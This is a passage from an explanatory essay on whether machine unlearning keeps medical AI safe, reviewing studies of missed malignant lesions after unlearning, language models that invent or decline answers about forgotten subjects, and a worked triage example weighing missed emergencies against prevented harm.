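Falcao and Cordeiro, in *Does Machine Unlearning Preserve Clinical Safety?*, counted the two errors separately. The Brazilian researchers trained classifiers to label images of skin lesions and bowel tissue as malignant or benign, then removed 20% or 50% of the training images. They measured clinical risk as

$$\text{Risk} = \frac{C_{FP}\,FP + C_{FN}\,FN}{N}$$

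where FP is the number of false alarms, FN the number of missed malignant cases, N the number of images, and each C the cost of that error. They calculated it once with equal costs and once with a missed case counted as 20 false alarms. The ratio of 20 is their choice, since no agreed figure exists.

The table shows results for skin lesions after 20% of the images were removed. The counts and risks follow from the rates that Falcao and Cordeiro report for 392 malignant and 1,613 benign test images. SalUn gives the forgotten images wrong labels but changes only the parameters that matter most to those images.

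| Method | Malignant lesions missed | False alarms | Risk, equal costs | Risk, a miss counted 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 90 | 274 | 0.18 | 1.04 |
| Further training on retained images | 114 | 210 | 0.16 | 1.24 |
| Random labels | 125 | 161 | 0.14 | 1.33 |
| SalUn | 110 | 194 | 0.15 | 1.19 |
| Risk-aware SalUn | 86 | 242 | 0.16 | 0.98 |

The random-labelling model missed 35 more malignant lesions than the retrained model, but it had the lowest risk when missed malignant lesions and false alarms counted equally. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on malignant and benign images, was 79%, against 80% for the retrained model, so a developer who checked only balanced accuracy would have approved it.

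Falcao and Cordeiro argue that random labelling trains a two-category classifier to label malignant images benign, because "benign" is the only wrong label available for them. Their method instead pushes the classifier's predictions on malignant images towards equal probabilities and changes labels only for benign images.

Wrong labels cannot be the whole explanation, because further training on retained images uses no wrong labels, and the resulting classifier still missed 24 more lesions than the retrained one. All five classifiers ranked malignant above benign images equally well, with an AUC of 0.90, where 1 is perfect. Unlearning therefore seems mostly to have moved the cut-off for calling a lesion malignant, and a hospital could move it back. The differences were also much smaller after removing 50% of the skin images, and on bowel tissue.

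The study still raises a useful question about what a model will output in place of the forgotten answers once a specialty is removed. If a patient describes a leaking wound and unlearning changes the model's answer from "urgent" to "harmless", the error is dangerous. If unlearning makes the answer uncertain instead, the system can send the patient to a nurse.

Forgetting could improve safety when the removed data were misleading, such as images from a faulty scanner. Nahass and colleagues report that their method was better than others at both forgetting and retaining in clinical imaging tests, including some that involved particular devices. Those results support using unlearning for maintenance, but they don't show that removing accurate medical knowledge makes a system safer.

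### Fluent answers after forgetting

A language model usually keeps answering questions about a subject after unlearning it. Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, give the example of Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker withdrew because it raised the risk of heart problems. After unlearning with RMU, the model invented a description of the drug, and after unlearning with NPO, it repeated meaningless tokens. A patient would notice that the repeated tokens were not an answer but could believe the invented description.

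Gu and colleagues unlearned hazardous biology from two models with seven and eight billion parameters and counted how often they declined questions on it. The RMU model declined only 1.4% of the time, compared with 1.9% for the original model. Further training to say "I don't know" raised the rate to 63.4%, but the model declined both a question and a simple follow-up only 26.2% of the time, so a patient who asked again would often get an answer.

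Gu and colleagues' remedy, ReVa, keeps the forgetting half of RMU's loss but replaces the random direction with one associated with declining, which they find from 20 questions that the unlearned model declines. After ReVa, the model declined 60.9% of questions once and 45.4% twice. When they used ReVa after another unlearning method, the share it declined twice rose to 63.0%, but more than a third of the questions still got an answer at least once.

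It is harder to establish whether a model can tell that it no longer knows something. Gu and colleagues added "I don't know" as a fifth option to multiple-choice questions. Models unlearned by gradient ascent chose it often, but they chose the option about as often when it read "I like the weather in California". When the researchers shuffled the options, these models picked "I don't know" about 20% of the time, the rate expected from random guessing. ReVa's model picked it in only 7.2% of questions, although it declined most questions in free text. Its refusals seem to be a learned response to certain kinds of question, and there is little sign that it can detect gaps in its knowledge.

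A learned refusal could still protect patients if it reliably sent them to a clinician. But a harmless question that mentions a craniotomy could also trigger it, and a patient who asks about a leaking wound and is told only "I don't know" may wait to seek care.

This goal conflicts with the usual standard for unlearning, which is a close match to a model retrained without the forgotten material. A model retrained without surgical texts would also guess fluently, as Rathi and Radford's filtered models did about botulism. *Wisdom is Knowing What not to Say* (Tan, Qu and colleagues, 2025) argues that matching the retrained model is the wrong aim where invented answers are dangerous, because a refusal is better. Its method reduces the model's attention to the words that carry the forgotten facts, so that the model omits them instead of inventing substitutes. Tan, Qu and colleagues tested it mainly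 on questions about fictional authors, where wrong answers harm no one.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 people tell a triage system they have palpitations and feel worried, and 200 of them have a serious physical cause. If the system recognises 90% of the serious cases, it misses 20. If removing knowledge of anxiety lowers the rate to 85%, it misses 30, so ten more people receive false reassurance.

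The assumed 2% share of serious cases is plausible. *Misdiagnosis of Supraventricular Tachycardia as Panic Attacks* (2025) cites a study in which one in ten emergency patients with palpitations had an abnormal rhythm, but many such rhythms are not dangerous, and people who consult an app are probably healthier than emergency patients. A loss of five points is plausible because gradient ascent lowered scores on the rest of the subject by 3.6 points in Su and colleagues' encyclopaedia test. The starting rate of 90% may be too high, given the ChatGPT Health results.

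Whether ten more missed cases would alarm a hospital depends on whether it measures them as a share of serious cases or of the people the system reassures. In *Anxiety about anxiety*, a survey of emergency clinicians, 52% would accept missing fewer than 1% of cases of acute coronary syndrome, which includes heart attacks, and 44% would accept 1% to 2%. In the example, the system misses 15% of serious cases after unlearning, far above these limits. But if it also reassures 6,000 healthy people, 30 of the 6,030 people it reassures are seriously ill. That share is 0.5%, which still looks acceptable, though it was 0.3% before unlearning.

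A small test would not reveal the loss either. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 85%, a developer would need about 700 serious cases for each model, or somewhat fewer if both models answered the same ones. The developer should also count false alarms. If forgetting panic made the system send another 1% of the 9,800 healthy people to hospital, that would be 98 unnecessary visits.

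### The harm that forgetting would have to prevent

Ten more missed cases could be worth accepting if forgetting prevented enough harm elsewhere. Suppose that B of the 10,000 users would come to harm from anxiety advice that the system should not have given, and that forgetting prevents a share f of this harm. If it also causes M more missed cases, each as bad as w of the harms prevented, then forgetting is worthwhile only if

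$$f\,B > w\,M$$

Suppose forgetting leads to ten more missed cases and works half the time. If a missed case is as bad as the harm forgetting is meant to prevent, B would have to be more than 20 for forgetting to make the system safer. If a missed case is 20 times as bad, B would have to be more than 400, or 4% of all users.

Nobody has published an estimate of B for anxiety or surgery. B depends on how many people ask for such advice, how many act on it and how badly they are hurt. It should include only the harm that gets past limits on use, such as a classifier that screens the model's answers, because a hospital could apply those limits without making the model forget anything.

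The share f is just as uncertain. Someone who wants to drain an abscess can ask a public model or go ahead without instructions, and the hospital's system might have lost the advice that would have stopped them. Removing surgical knowledge might protect a few people who would try a procedure at home, but the harm would fall on the much larger group recovering from operations.

A hospital could estimate much of this before removing any knowledge. It could run the intact system with limits on use, count the forbidden answers it still gives, and ask the patients who received them what they did next. It could then give the intact and unlearned models the same clinician-written descriptions of palpitations and leaking wounds, and count the emergencies each one misses.
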